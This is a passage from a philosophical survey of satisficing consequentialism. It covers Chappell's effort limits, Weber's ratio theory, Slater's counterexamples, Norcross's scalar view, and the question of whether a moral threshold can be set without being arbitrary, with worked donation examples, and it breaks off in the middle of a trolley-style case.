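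Chappell's second condition is meant for cases like Horton's collapsing building, this time with two children inside. Suppose losing your arms is too much to demand, so you may do nothing. A simpler theory, which Slater calls simple effort-satisficing, would require you only to do at least as much good as you could within the limit. You can save nobody within the limit, so saving one child would be more than enough. Chappell's second condition forbids saving only one, because you could save both and still lose only your arms.

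Horton noticed an odd consequence of this verdict. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, then someone who isn't willing to save both apparently ought to save neither. Theron Pummer replies in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) that some permissions are conditional. On his view, saving only one child is wrong, but it is permissible *given* that you aren't going to save both. Chappell could accept this reply, though he would have to add it to his theory.

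Constrained maximising also avoids treating effortless acts, such as sending the text message, as supererogatory. Chappell holds that only acts that demand more than the acceptable burden can go beyond the call of duty.

### Why Chappell measures burdens by willpower

Chappell prefers to measure a burden by willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to act. With exercise, for example, this is the effort of going to the gym, not of lifting the weights. He gives three reasons for preferring this to the more obvious measure, which is how much well-being the agent loses.

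The first comes from a pair of cases. In one, you could save many lives by donating a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the other, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking and dreamed about it, so you are fairly used to the idea when you wake up. You would lose the same amount of money in both cases, but Chappell thinks asking you to leave the transfer in place is less demanding than asking you to make it.

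He also points out that we can find it hard to do things that are good for us. A lazy person may know that exercise would make him feel better, even during the workout, and still struggle to begin. The demand to exercise feels burdensome because of the effort it takes, not because of any lost well-being.

The third reason is a reply to the philosopher David Sobel, who asked why people call a morality too demanding if it requires the rich to give to the poor, but not if it lets the poor go without, even though the poor lose far more. Chappell answers that a permissive morality leaves the poor badly off but doesn't require them to do anything difficult.

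He therefore replaces "burden" in his formula with willpower, and "acceptably burdensome" with an effort limit, X. This limit depends on how much willpower a person with adequate concern for others would be willing to use. Like Weber, he connects permissibility with blame, and he thinks we still have most reason to do what is best. He later defended this combination in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2019).

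An act can also take little effort but have a high cost. Chappell imagines Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and can save either his best friend or five strangers. Choosing the strangers would take no effort now, but when the pill wears off he will be devastated for the rest of his life. Chappell accepts that Adam must save the strangers, and suspects that people who disagree don't really think that saving them is best. That explanation wouldn't work if we gave the pill to the rescuer in Horton's case, because almost everyone agrees that it would be better to save two children than to keep your arms, yet many would say that you may keep them even if the pill made it easy to give them up. Chappell allows that someone who finds such verdicts unacceptable could count both willpower and lost well-being, though this raises the question of how to weigh them.

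Chappell thinks the most serious objection concerns personal projects that take willpower. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and Nora could nearly always do more good by using that willpower to help people. His formula then implies that training is wrong, even on an evening when she may stay on the sofa. Chappell replies that a lifelong policy of never using willpower on personal projects would be very burdensome, so giving up the marathon may take more effort than it seems to. He calls this reply promising but not decisive. It works less well for someone who could easily give up her hobbies, and Chappell accepts that she should give them up.

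In his doctoral thesis, *You want me to do what?!*, Slater treats difficulty as a possible excuse for failing to meet a demand, not as what makes the demand excessive. This fits many ordinary judgements. If a man's fear of water kept him from pulling a child out of a shallow pond, we might not blame him much, but we would hesitate to say he had done nothing wrong. Chappell cannot as easily call an act wrong but excusable, because he explains wrongness in terms of blame.

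### The second-best charity

Slater objected in 2020 that Chappell's theory is too strict with people who do more than they have to. It implies that you act wrongly if you take your mother to your favourite restaurant when she would have enjoyed hers a little more, even if you could permissibly have stayed at home. It also implies that someone who gives away a large part of her income acts wrongly if she chooses the second-best charity.

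Weber develops the charity example into a dilemma. You are going to donate all your savings, far more than morality requires. One charity fights hunger. The other does slightly less good, but you would prefer to support it because it funds research on the disease your mother spent her career trying to cure. Is giving to the hunger charity a greater burden for you than giving to the research charity?

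If such a slight preference doesn't count as a burden, the donations are equally burdensome, and you must give to the hunger charity. Many people find this too harsh. If the preference does count, you may give to the research instead, but other slight preferences must count too. Suppose you can save either two or three people from a burning building, and any rescue is burdensome enough to be optional. If you dislike the third person, saving him is slightly more of a burden, so you may leave him behind.

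Slater concedes that Chappell might call the second-best donation a minor wrong that warrants no criticism. But Chappell can't easily say this, because he understands a wrong act as one that warrants blame. He would do better to say that the donor deserves a little blame for her choice of charity, which is compatible with admiring her for giving so much.

### When a little more effort would do far more good

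Slater (2023) objects that the theory is also too lenient, and gives a recipe for constructing counterexamples. For example, someone may permissibly do nothing, but she could produce 10 units of good with 5 units of effort, or 10,000 with slightly more. Chappell's theory permits her to produce only 10, because no better outcome is available at that level of effort.

For instance, suppose the second child in Horton's case has a cold, which you would catch by saving her. Knowing this makes it very slightly harder to save both children than to save one, so Chappell's theory permits you to sacrifice your arms and leave her to die. The same recipe produces a case where the theory permits murder. In Weber's version, a bear trap has caught your leg while a trolley is heading towards a group of people. If you tear yourself free, you will lose the leg, but you can either reach a nearby bridge and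 push a heavy man onto the track, or reach a slightly more distant bridge and push a sandbag. Chappell's theory permits you to kill the man to avoid a few more moments of painful hobbling.

Chappell agrees that such choices are wrong, and says the effort limit should vary with the context to exclude them. Sometimes this works. If all Mary has to do is push a sandbag, anyone with adequate concern for others would make the effort, so the limit is high enough to require it. But when the child has a cold, no single limit can allow you to stay outside or save both children while forbidding you to save only one. A limit high enough to require saving both rules out staying outside, and a limit low enough to allow staying outside also allows saving only one.

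A consequentialist might complain that the objection relies on intuitions about murder that she doesn't share. Slater replies that satisficers also relied on intuitions when they rejected maximising as too demanding. The objection can also be made using the example of the child with a cold, which doesn't involve murder.

### Slater's attempts to repair the theory

Slater tries several repairs on Chappell's behalf. The simplest is to require people who go beyond the limit to do the most good they can with roughly the effort they make. A tiny difference in effort would then no longer justify doing much less good.

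It is hard to decide how often to apply this rule. Suppose a donor finds any sum from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, but finds £100 harder. A donation of £50 saves one child, each further penny does a tiny amount of good, and £100 saves two children. If she compares only the sums that feel about as hard to give as £50, she must give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys. Yet one more pound would have saved another child. If she has to repeat the comparison at each new level, £99 may lead to £100, then to £110, until she could end up giving away nearly everything she has.

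Slater's next suggestion is to forbid an act only if similar effort would do *significantly* more good. This lets you take your mother to either restaurant. But if "significantly" means by a large proportion, the rule permits murder when enough lives are at stake, just as a percentage threshold did. If one life is always significant, the donor must again give more whenever a few more pounds would save another life, yet someone who gives only the minimum has done nothing wrong. Slater calls this the worst of both worlds, since it is harsh to generous people and lenient to everyone else.

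He finds it more promising to divide the extra good an alternative would do by the extra effort it would take, and to forbid an act if any alternative has a high enough ratio. Saving the second child does a great deal of good and only gives you a cold, so leaving her behind is forbidden. Giving to the best charity instead of the second-best may do too little extra good to justify overriding your preference.

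Slater's counterexample is an agent who hates Bob and could stop a trolley with either a sandbag or Bob's body. She can reach the sandbag or a gun, but she would lose her legs on either path, so she is permitted to stay where she is. Most people would find the path to the gun at least as hard to take as the path to the sandbag, knowing what they were going to do with the gun. But this agent has such a strong urge to shoot Bob that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower. The one extra life saved is small relative to that extra effort, so she is permitted to shoot him.

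If a satisficer measured the effort that a typical person would need, the agent's hatred would make no difference, and she would have to spare Bob. Slater objects that this abandons a main reason for caring about effort, which is that morality makes demands on the will of the particular person who has to act. But it seems a satisficer could avoid this objection by counting all of a person's actual effort except the part that comes from malice. This would still allow for the difficulties of someone who is depressed or frightened.

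Chappell similarly says that malicious people lack adequate concern for others, so their effort limit rises as high as they need to overcome the malice. This forbids someone to spoil a good outcome out of spite. But shooting Bob has a *better* outcome than staying put, since it saves everyone on the trolley. So raising the limit just enough for the agent to restrain herself doesn't make shooting him wrong. If the limit rises far enough to require her to take the path to the sandbag, she must lose her legs, although a kinder person would be allowed to stay put. Chappell accepts that people may sometimes give in to malice as a necessary step towards doing more good. His example is someone who can't both resist popping a child's bubble and find the willpower to make an important donation.

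### Weber's ratio

Weber blames these problems on the fixed limit. He thinks there is no level of burden below which we must always do what is best, and no level above which morality can't require anything. He gives a case against each of these levels.

In *Flowers*, a billing error has left you with a spare bouquet. Your elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Taking it to her is well within any plausible limit on required effort, so Chappell's theory requires it. Weber thinks this is excessive because so little is at stake. He also rejects the suggestion that you deserve a tiny amount of blame, because moral blame is serious and hard to dismiss, and your neighbour would be mistaken to resent you for staying in.

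In *Train*, you are stuck on a railway track in front of an express train full of passengers. You can save yourself only by setting off a device that would kill most of them. Letting the train crush you is an enormous burden, but Weber thinks you have to do it. He reads Chappell's view as making it optional. This may be unfair to Chappell, who could say that anyone with adequate concern for others must be willing to make an enormous effort when so many lives are at stake. Even so, a flexible limit wouldn't solve the problem of the child with a cold.

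Weber's proposal, which he calls ratio satisficing utilitarianism, has no fixed limit. An act is permissible if and only if

- no alternative that is equally or less burdensome has a better outcome, and
- no alternative that is more burdensome has an outcome better by enough to justify the extra burden.

To apply the second condition, we compare a more burdensome alternative *a* with the act *b*:

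ratio = (good of *a* − good of *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

If the ratio reaches a required level, *b* is wrong. Weber doesn't say what that level is. Scheffler's prerogative has the same structure, but Weber doesn't claim that an agent's own interests have extra weight in what she has most reason to do.

Suppose someone can do nothing (burden 0, good 0), carry out a small rescue (burden 10, good 12), or carry out a large one (burden 11, good 100).

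| Comparison | Extra good ÷ extra burden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small rescue instead of nothing | 12 ÷ 10 | 1.2 |
| Large rescue instead of nothing | 100 ÷ 11 | about 9.1 |
| Large rescue instead of small rescue | 88 ÷ 1 | 88 |

The large rescue scores 9.1 against doing nothing and 88 against the small rescue. If the required ratio is 5, both alternatives are wrong and only the large rescue is permissible. If the required ratio is 10, the small rescue is still wrong, but doing nothing is permissible because 9.1 is below the threshold. The agent may then do nothing or carry out the large rescue, which is the pattern that no fixed limit could produce.

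| Rule | Nothing | Small rescue | Large rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappell, limit of 5 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Chappell, limit of 10 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Chappell, limit of 11 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Weber, ratio of 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Weber, ratio of 10 | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

Weber can also count slight preferences as burdens without letting them justify too much. A preference for medical research may justify a slightly less effective donation, but a dislike of the third person in the burning building can't justify leaving him to die, because saving him does so much good for so little extra burden. The marathon remains a problem because training for it can still be wrong if burdens are measured by willpower. The first condition makes it wrong if volunteering is no harder than training, and the second makes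 it wrong if volunteering is slightly harder but does far more good.

### Objections to the ratio

Weber considers the worry that a constant ratio could require someone to give everything away in small steps. Suppose again that every €50 saves a life. If you must give the first €50, it seems you must also give the next, and so on. After giving €1,000 to save 20 lives, you would still have to save the 21st. Weber accepts that obligations can become this burdensome, but asks whether they should grow more slowly.

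The philosopher Ulla Wessels suggests a "bulk discount" for people who already carry heavy burdens. To apply this discount, Weber puts each burden through an exponential function before calculating the ratio. If the function is 2 to the power of the burden, for example, going from a burden of 1 to 2 counts as 4 − 2 = 2, while going from 10 to 11 counts as 2,048 − 1,024 = 1,024. The second sacrifice would then have to do 512 times as much good as the first to be required.

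Weber thinks this is unnecessary. As you keep giving, each €50 becomes a greater burden because you have less money left. Similarly, if the 21st hour of hard work takes more willpower than the first, the ratio already reflects this, and if it doesn't, he sees no reason to treat the two hours differently.

That explains why the demands grow more slowly, but not why they should stop near the point common sense suggests. Suppose saving a life produces 1,000 units of good, and a well-off donor's first €50 costs her 0.1 units of well-being. The ratio of net gain to burden for giving it is nearly 10,000. In *Train*, suppose 300 passengers would die if you used the device, and your own death would cost you 1,000 units. Letting the train hit you produces a net gain of 299,000 units for a burden of 1,000, so the ratio is 299. A required ratio high enough to let the donor keep her first €50 would also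 let you blow up the train. A ratio low enough to protect the passengers would make her keep giving at least until another €50 cost her about 3.3 units, over thirty times as much as the first.

Our reaction to *Train* may also have more to do with killing than with the number of lives. Suppose you were standing safely beside the track and could save the same passengers only by throwing yourself in front of the train. Many people would call this heroic rather than obligatory, yet the ratio is the same if we measure burdens by lost well-being. The problem is clearer in Weber's other example, in which you and a stranger both need the same drug to survive. He says common-sense morality forbids you to kill the stranger for it, and takes this as evidence that there is no limit on burdens. But if your lives are equally valuable, sparing the stranger doesn't have a better outcome, so Weber's own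 theory permits you to kill him, whatever the required ratio is.

He also asks whether his threshold causes trouble for acts that only just reach or miss it. He argues that earlier thresholds failed because they applied to the good alone or to the burden alone, and so did not respond to important changes in the other, whereas a ratio always responds to both. A tiny difference can still make a permissible act wrong, but this is also true of maximising, where an act becomes wrong as soon as an alternative is slightly better.

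### The agent who hates Bob

Weber's only comment on the ratio Slater considered is that it came with a fixed limit on burdens. Removing the limit doesn't help Bob. Suppose each life is worth 100 units of good, the required ratio is 10, and there are ten people on the trolley. In this example, only the lives count as good, and burdens are measured by willpower.

| What the agent does | Good | Burden |
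|---|---|---|
| Stays where she is | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the gun and shoots Bob | 900 | 120 |
| Goes to the sandbag | 1,000 | 170 |

She may stay where she is, because compared with doing nothing, shooting Bob produces only 7.5 units of good per unit of burden, and using the sandbag produces about 5.9. But she may also shoot Bob, because using the sandbag instead would produce 100 more units of good for 50 more units of burden, a ratio of only 2. If she hated him less, so that using the sandbag was only 5 units harder than shooting him, the ratio would be 20 and she would have to spare him.

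Weber tries to stay neutral about whether burdens are losses of well-being or demands on the will, but this case makes that difficult. If burdens are losses of well-being, and frustrating a murderous urge doesn't count as one, then both paths burden her equally and Weber's first condition forbids her to shoot Bob. If burdens are demands on the will, he needs an extra rule that excludes effort due to malice. The link he draws between wrongness and blame could support such a rule, since hating Bob is no defence for killing him.

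But excluding malice wouldn't be enough. An agent might have nothing against Bob but be terrified of heights, and have to cross a high bridge to reach the sandbag. With the same numbers, her fear would make it permissible for her to shoot him. Changing the required ratio wouldn't help, because it would have to be above 7.5 to let her stay where she is and no higher than 2 to forbid her to shoot Bob.

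## Can any threshold be set without being arbitrary?

Weber doesn't say what ratio of good to burden morality requires, and Chappell takes his limit on effort from a separate theory of blame. A satisficer who counts only the good also has to set a threshold. Turri says one of the main challenges for satisficers is to explain when an outcome is good enough. He suggests that donating $100 might be enough, and that nobody acts wrongly by giving 5 per cent of their income to famine relief instead of 50, but he gives no reason for setting the threshold at $100 or 5 per cent. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson and Elliot (2009) ask of a theory that requires 20 per cent of the best, "Why not 19.9% or 20.1%?"

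### What "arbitrary" can mean

Suppose a satisficer tells Clara that she must give at least 10 per cent of her after-tax income to charity. Someone who calls this figure arbitrary may mean that no reason favours 10 per cent over 9 or 11. This is the most serious complaint, because Clara can fairly ask why she should care about a requirement that nobody can justify.

The critic may instead mean that "enough" is vague. Perhaps €5 is clearly too little and €25,000 is clearly enough, but nobody can name the exact euro at which too little becomes enough. This is less worrying, because some people are clearly tall and others clearly short even though no exact height separates them. A satisficer could have good reasons to place the line somewhere between €3,000 and €8,000 but no reason to prefer one figure in that range over another.

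A critic may also object that an exact line separates acts that are almost the same. If Clara must give €5,000, then giving €4,999 is wrong, although it does nearly as much good. Weber points out that maximising also draws an exact line, and that someone who thinks the slightly smaller donation should be permissible is objecting to where the line is, not to the existence of a line. A satisficer could also say that Clara deserves very little blame for the missing euro.

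An exact threshold puts nearly equal cases on opposite sides, and blurring it to avoid this makes it vague. Neither making the threshold exact nor blurring it gives Clara a reason to accept it.

### A morality without requirements

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that consequentialists should not set a threshold for right action. Suppose Smith is deciding whether to give 9 or 10 per cent of his income, and Jones whether to give 11 or 12. For each man, the extra 1 per cent is $5,000. If the threshold is 10 per cent, only Smith is choosing between right and wrong. But a utilitarian would try equally hard to persuade each man to give the higher amount, because the extra $5,000 would do as much good from either.

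Norcross then makes the example harder for believers in a threshold. If the difference between right and wrong matters at all, it should outweigh some small difference in the good done. Suppose the threshold is $10,000, and Smith is wavering between giving $10,000 and $9,000, while Jones is wavering between $9,000 and $7,999. A utilitarian still wouldn't think it more important to persuade Smith, because persuading Jones would raise one dollar more.

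The charge of arbitrariness applies to maximising too, because the amount of good an act does is a matter of degree, and a line drawn anywhere on that scale, even at the top, needs some explanation. The importance we attach to winning a race, even by a fraction of a second, may suggest that the best option has a special status. Norcross replies that this is a convention, as is giving medals to the top three. A ban on breaking promises avoids the problem, because an act either breaks a promise or it doesn't.

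On Norcross's scalar view, acts are better or worse than their alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts, and there is no further fact about which of them morality requires. Clara has more moral reason to give €10,000 than €5,000, but she isn't required to give any particular sum. Some philosophers object that such a theory can't guide anyone. Norcross answers that knowing one act is better already gives us a reason to choose it, just as knowing that cauliflower is healthier than pizza gives us a reason to choose cauliflower. Slote first developed the scalar view because of the worry about arbitrary lines, in the same 1985 book in which he defended satisficing.

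The argument about persuasion shows that a utilitarian bystander has no reason to care which side of the line a donor is on, but it doesn't show that there is no line. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell points out that consequentialists care only about promoting value, so they would be indifferent to the line even if it existed. Whether Smith acts wrongly might still matter to Smith, for instance because it determines whether he should feel guilty. *Degrees and Demands*, a reply to Norcross's later book, agrees that moral reasons come in degrees but argues that morality does make demands, and that these sometimes come in degrees too.

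Norcross explains our belief in supererogation by saying that some acts are much better than we would expect from a reasonably decent person. He doesn't think this marks a real boundary in morality. But if we know roughly what such a person would do, a satisficer can ask why that isn't the required level.

### Lines that people agree on

Norcross doesn't want everyone to stop talking about right and wrong. Societies that believe in a clear line between the two may be happier, and we can compare possible lines by their results. *Morality by degrees* (Norcross 2020) adds that the meaning of words such as "right" depends on context, so people can still use them to make true or false claims.

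He describes the line between giving 9 and 10 per cent as "conventional and arbitrary", but a convention can have good reasons behind it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is no better than one of 49, but there are good reasons to have one limit that every driver knows, and to set it nearer 50 than 150. A driver therefore has good reason to keep to 50. She would have no such reason to obey a number that someone had picked at random and kept secret.

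Agreement can select a figure from a range that other reasons support, but it can't justify the range. If Clara's town has settled on 10 per cent, people can remember the figure, check whether they have met it, and count on others to do the same. That may be a reason for her to give €5,000 rather than €4,800. But the town could have settled on 0.1 per cent, which is just as easy to remember, and people in extreme poverty could reasonably object to that.

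Chappell thinks it would be a mistake to care about a merely conventional line. That seems too strong, given how useful some conventions are. But he is right that critics of the scalar view want more than a convention. They want a level that Clara must reach even if her neighbours have never agreed on one.

### Six answers for one donor

To compare the proposals for such a level, suppose that €500 lets a charity lift one person out of poverty for a year, which adds 10 units of well-being. Twenty million people need this help, and ten million people, including Clara, each have €50,000 a year. Hardly anyone else is giving. Giving her first €500 would lower Clara's well-being by 0.5 units, and the loss from giving another €500 doubles each time her remaining income halves.

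| What is supposed to fix the level | What Clara must give |
|---|---|
| Everyone having a decent life | About €47,500 |
| Leaving the world better than it would otherwise be | €1, or perhaps nothing |
| A fair share of the collective task | €1,000 |
| The rule that would be best if 90 per cent accepted it | About €1,110 |
| An exchange rate of 9 units of good per unit of burden | About €25,000 |
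| The norms of blame | €3,000, if that is what adequate concern for others involves |

A natural choice for what Hurka calls an absolute threshold is that everyone has a decent life. There is a good reason to set the threshold there, because people below it lack things they need. Judging what counts as decent is difficult, but the judgement is about people's lives, not about how much we would like donors to give.

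But it sets a level for the world, not for Clara. She can't bring twenty million people up to it, so, as *Satisficing and Substantive Values* explains, she must do all she can. That means giving until another €500 would take 10 units from her and give 10 to someone else. She reaches that point when she has only €2,500 left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version on which only a reasonable percentage of people need to reach the level. This could make the goal easier to achieve, but someone then has to explain why the percentage should be 90 and not 80.

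**Leaving the world better.** Jamieson and Elliot propose that an action is right if it improves the world. The line between better and worse is natural, unlike a threshold of 20 per cent of the best. They add an efficiency requirement, so Clara must do as much good as she can with whatever effort she makes. She could still meet both requirements by giving one euro to the most effective charity, unless giving more took no more effort.

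We also need to know what the world must be better *than*. Jamieson and Elliot consider several baselines:

- **The world as it was before she acted.** If a good harvest is about to lift half a million people out of poverty, Clara may do nothing, or even some harm. If a drought is about to push half a million people into poverty, she must make up for it, which would cost €250 million.
- **The world if she did nothing.** This gives moral weight to the difference between acting and not acting, which consequentialists usually reject. It also goes wrong when anything she did would make matters worse, because it would tell her to do the least harmful thing instead of staying still.
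- **The world if she followed her own inclinations.** If Clara would give €2,000 out of habit, she must now give more than that, while a miser who would have given nothing need only give €1.
- **The world if she didn't exist.** Jamieson and Elliot settle on this one.

Under the last baseline, Clara may not have to give even €1, because if she enjoys her life and does no harm, the world is probably already better than it would be without her. She could also suppress her generous habits and give less than she would have given without thinking about morality. Jamieson and Elliot reply that suppressing a good habit takes effort, so the efficiency requirement would usually rule this out. Where it doesn't, they are willing to accept the result.

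The article *Progressive Consequentialism* rejects the other baselines mostly because of their implications in particular cases, so the choice of baseline again relies on intuitions about cases. The larger problem is that its threshold is so low. In the abstract of his talk *Improving Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson acknowledges that theories of this kind must answer the charge that they permit too much, and says he has a version that can. Vorobej's 2024 book, also called *Progressive Consequentialism*, starts from the same idea that we must leave the world in better shape than we found it.

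The philosopher Liam Murphy sets the threshold at a fair share, so you must do only as much as you would have to do if everyone else were doing their duty. In Clara's case, helping all 20 million people at €500 each would cost €10 billion, or €1,000 for each of ten million contributors. Clara must therefore help two people, and she may stop there even though hardly anyone else is giving.

Murphy's reason is that your duty shouldn't become heavier because other people neglect theirs. Someone could accept this principle of fairness before knowing what sum it would produce. However, it divides up a task and doesn't determine how big the task is. If the poor were entitled to €5,000 each, Clara's share would be €10,000. The principle also gives the wrong answer in some rescues. The Stanford entry describes two people who could save a life by paying $10 each. If one refuses, the other has no duty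 on Murphy's view to pay the full $20, and the victim may die.

Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism permits acts that follow the moral rules whose acceptance by a large majority of people, say 90 per cent, would have the best consequences. Suppose that the best rule about giving raises exactly the €10 billion, and that everyone who accepts the rule follows it. If nine million of the ten million donors accept it, each of them must give about €1,110. Like Murphy's proposal, this one has a rationale that doesn't depend on our reactions to particular donations.

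But the 90 per cent is itself a threshold. If we supposed that 80 per cent accepted the rule, Clara would have to give €1,250, and at 50 per cent she would have to give €2,000. The answer also depends on how people would respond to different rules. The Stanford entry asks whether a demanding rule that people obey 30 per cent of the time might do more good than an easier one that they obey 80 per cent of the time. For example, a rule of giving €3,000 would then raise an average of €900 from each person, while a rule of giving €1,000 would raise only €800. (Hooker also counts the cost of getting people to accept a rule, which could favour the easier one.)

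We may never know which rule is best, but that doesn't make the level it sets arbitrary. A more troubling problem is that which rule is best depends on what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it, when hardly anyone does. Clara can ask why that imaginary situation should settle what she owes to people who are poor now.

Weber uses an exchange rate, requiring a further sacrifice when it does enough good in proportion to the burden. Clara's first €500 produces 10 units for someone else and she loses 0.5, so the net gain is 9.5, which is 19 times her loss. When she has €25,000 left, she loses 1 unit by giving another €500, and the net gain is 9 times her loss. At €12,500 she loses 2 units, and the net gain of 8 is 4 times her loss. If morality requires only sacrifices with a ratio of at least 20, she need not give anything. If the required ratio is 9, she must give about €25,000, and if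 it is 4, about €37,500.

Weber says that choosing the required ratio would take careful consideration of different cases. He also says that intuitions about demandingness motivate his theory, not a general principle about value. So his ratio, more than any other proposal here, would be a summary of our intuitions about cases. It would still add something to them, since a ratio we chose because of one case would commit us to verdicts in others.

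Chappell describes a view that could give the exchange rate an independent basis. If moral and self-interested reasons both have real strengths, there is a fact about when Clara's reasons to keep her money are strong enough to justify refusing. A complete theory of practical reason would specify that point, though nobody has such a theory. Weber can't easily use this idea, because he wants his theory to be compatible with the utilitarian view that Clara always has most reason to do what is best.

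### Blame as the source of the level

Chappell thinks the question "how much is enough?" is hard partly because it is incomplete, and that we should first ask what status an act is supposed to gain by being good enough. His answer is minimal decency, which he understands as the absence of grounds for blame. He therefore ties his limit on willpower to the effort that adequate concern for others would take.

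Suppose that someone with adequate concern and Clara's income would give €3,000. If Clara is fairly kind, giving this much might take her 5 units of willpower. Her selfish brother, who earns the same, might need 20. His limit is therefore four times as high as hers, but each of them must give €3,000, so people can't reduce their duties by being selfish.

The appeal to blame also explains why there should be a line at all. The good that donations do rises smoothly, but there is a clear difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming them. Chappell offers this as a solution to Murphy's worry that there was no principled way to limit how much a duty to help others can require people to sacrifice.

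Norcross considered explaining wrongness in this way and rejected it. He thinks a utilitarian must judge blaming, like any other act, by its consequences. He imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Making her a scapegoat might do a little more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong. Chappell agrees about Agnes, but he distinguishes whether blame is warranted from whether expressing it is useful. Similarly, it can be useful to show fear when there is nothing to be afraid of. A consequentialist can judge all acts by their results and still accept that emotions should be judged by other standards.

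This distinction allows Chappell to combine the three kinds of theory, a position he calls deontic pluralism. Each theory answers a different question about Clara:

- **The scalar account** tells her how strong her reasons are. The more good a donation would do, the more reason she has to make it.
- **The maximising account** tells her what she has most reason to do, which is to give about €47,500.
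- **The satisficing account** tells her what she is obliged to do, which is to give enough to avoid deserving blame.

These claims don't conflict, because "ought" has a different meaning in each of the last two. Chappell denies that wrongness is a property we can't explain in other terms. He thinks such a property fits badly with consequentialism, and that if wrongness were like this, Norcross would be right to call any line arbitrary.

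The maximising "ought" gives people an ideal to aspire to, while the satisficing "ought" sets a minimum for which we may hold each other to account. We may criticise someone who falls below minimal decency, but above that level it is usually not our business to ask, "How much exactly did you give to charity last year?" Imperfect people can also fall back on this minimum when they don't live up to the ideal. Clara could adopt many standards between the two, and Chappell thinks nothing determines which of them she should aim at, except that doing more good is better.

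The disagreement with Norcross is now fairly small. Both sides hold that better outcomes give us stronger reasons, and neither thinks that crossing the threshold creates an extra reason to act. They still disagree about whether blame can be warranted independently of its usefulness. It is hard to deny that it can, since we already call someone's resentment of a friend unfair without asking what the resentment achieved.

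### Are norms of blame stable enough?

Norms of blame vary between times and places. Chappell quotes the philosopher Peter Railton as saying that we clearly call actions wrong only when they are "far enough below normal expectations to warrant real criticism". If normal expectations set the line, Clara's duty depends on her neighbours. She might have to give €5,000 in a generous town and nothing in a stingy one, even though the people who need the money are equally poor.

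If common practice sets the threshold, falling standards would cancel obligations, and people could free themselves from a duty by neglecting it together. Setting the threshold this way might seem acceptable when standards are rising. Jamieson and Elliot quote John Stuart Mill's remark that in an improving society, what was once uncommon virtue becomes common and then counts as an obligation.

Chappell can answer that he means the blame people deserve, not the blame they receive, so a stingy town may fail to blame people who deserve it. That makes the standard more stable, but we can no longer find it by observing what people resent. We need to know how much concern for others is adequate, and "adequate" needs explaining as much as "enough" did. Chappell assumes that theorists of blame can draw this line. He also allows that where they draw it may depend partly on our judgements about how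 much effort morality can require. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but it makes the appeal to blame less independent. If we decide that adequate concern involves giving €3,000 because that seems a reasonable amount to require, we can't then cite adequate concern as the reason for requiring €3,000.

Blame also depends on what an agent has in mind. In *Deontic Pluralism*, Chappell says that neglecting a need shows less good will when the need is more salient, or more vivid to the agent. Suppose Clara gives €2,000 in January and would deserve no blame for stopping there. In February she watches a film about the people she could help. Refusing to give more may now show a lack of concern that it didn't before, even if the film taught her nothing new. It seems odd that the film could increase what she owes them, or that she could keep her obligations low by not watching it. Chappell could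 say that avoiding the film for that reason would itself be blameworthy, but this reply wouldn't cover someone who never came across it.

Norms of blame are most reliable at the extremes. If Clara spends everything on herself while knowing how much €500 could help others, she shows little concern for them, and if she gives away half her income, nobody could reasonably accuse her of indifference. These cases are enough to support a requirement to give something substantial, though its limits are vague. A convention such as giving 10 per cent could then set an exact figure, provided there was already good reason to think people with her income who gave much less cared too little.

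## Are satisficers safe from maximisers without constraints?

Suppose Clara gives a charity €5,000, which is all that morality requires of her. A maximiser with access to her bank account then takes another €20,000 and sends it to the same charity. The money lifts 40 people out of poverty for a year, and they gain far more than Clara loses. A satisficing view doesn't require Clara to give this money, but nothing in the view makes it wrong for the maximiser to take it.

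A permission to do less concerns only what its holder may do. Muñoz, in *From Rights to Prerogatives*, distinguishes it from a right against interference and shows that someone can have either without the other. If a man tells you that you may have his treasure if you can find it, he may still keep it, but he no longer has a right that you let him. Conversely, if everyone promises not to stop a sect from feeding its children a harmful herb, the sect gains a right against interference, but feeding them the herb is still wrong. Clara, like the man with the treasure, has the permission without the right.

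### Why the best act is always permissible

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, Vallentyne calls the relevant condition value promotion: if one act is permissible and another available act has a better outcome, the second act is permissible too. It follows that the best act is always permissible:

1. In any choice, at least one act is permissible. Call it P.
2. If nothing has a better outcome than P, then P is a best act, and it is permissible.
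3. If some other act is best, its outcome is better than P's, so by value promotion it is permissible too.

(Acts that tie for best are all permissible, because Vallentyne also assumes that acts with equally good outcomes have the same status.) A badly designed threshold can make every option wrong, in which case Step 1 fails. A satisficer can fix this by permitting the best option when nothing is good enough, but that still guarantees the conclusion.

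The more elaborate theories give the same result.

| Theory | Why the best act passes |
|---|---|
| Bradley's absolute formula | It permits any act that maximises utility |
| Bradley's comparative formula | The best act doesn't fall short of the best at all |
| Rogers's principle | An act is right if it maximises utility |
| Chappell's constrained maximising | The best outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative |
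| Weber's ratio | No alternative has a better outcome, whatever its burden |

Chappell and Weber reject value promotion. Both of their views can permit someone to stay outside Horton's collapsing building but forbid her to go in and save only one of the two people, although saving one is better than saving nobody. Both views still permit the best act, because their conditions rule out an act only when some alternative has a better outcome.

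### Ann and Ben

A runaway cart is heading for two strangers who can't move. Ann stands beside the rails wearing a heavy pack. If she steps in front of the cart, it will stop, but it will crush her. Ben has no pack and couldn't stop the cart with his body, but he could push Ann in front of it. Each of the three lives is worth 30 units. The world will be worth 40 if nobody does anything, and 70 if Ann dies and the strangers live. Nobody else will ever find out what happened, so public trust won't be affected.

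Suppose an outcome worth 40 is good enough. Ann may stay where she is. Ben may leave her alone, but he may also push her, because an outcome worth 70 is more than good enough. Ann and Ben are invented, so these verdicts and the ones that follow are inferences from the theories' formulas, not claims by their authors.

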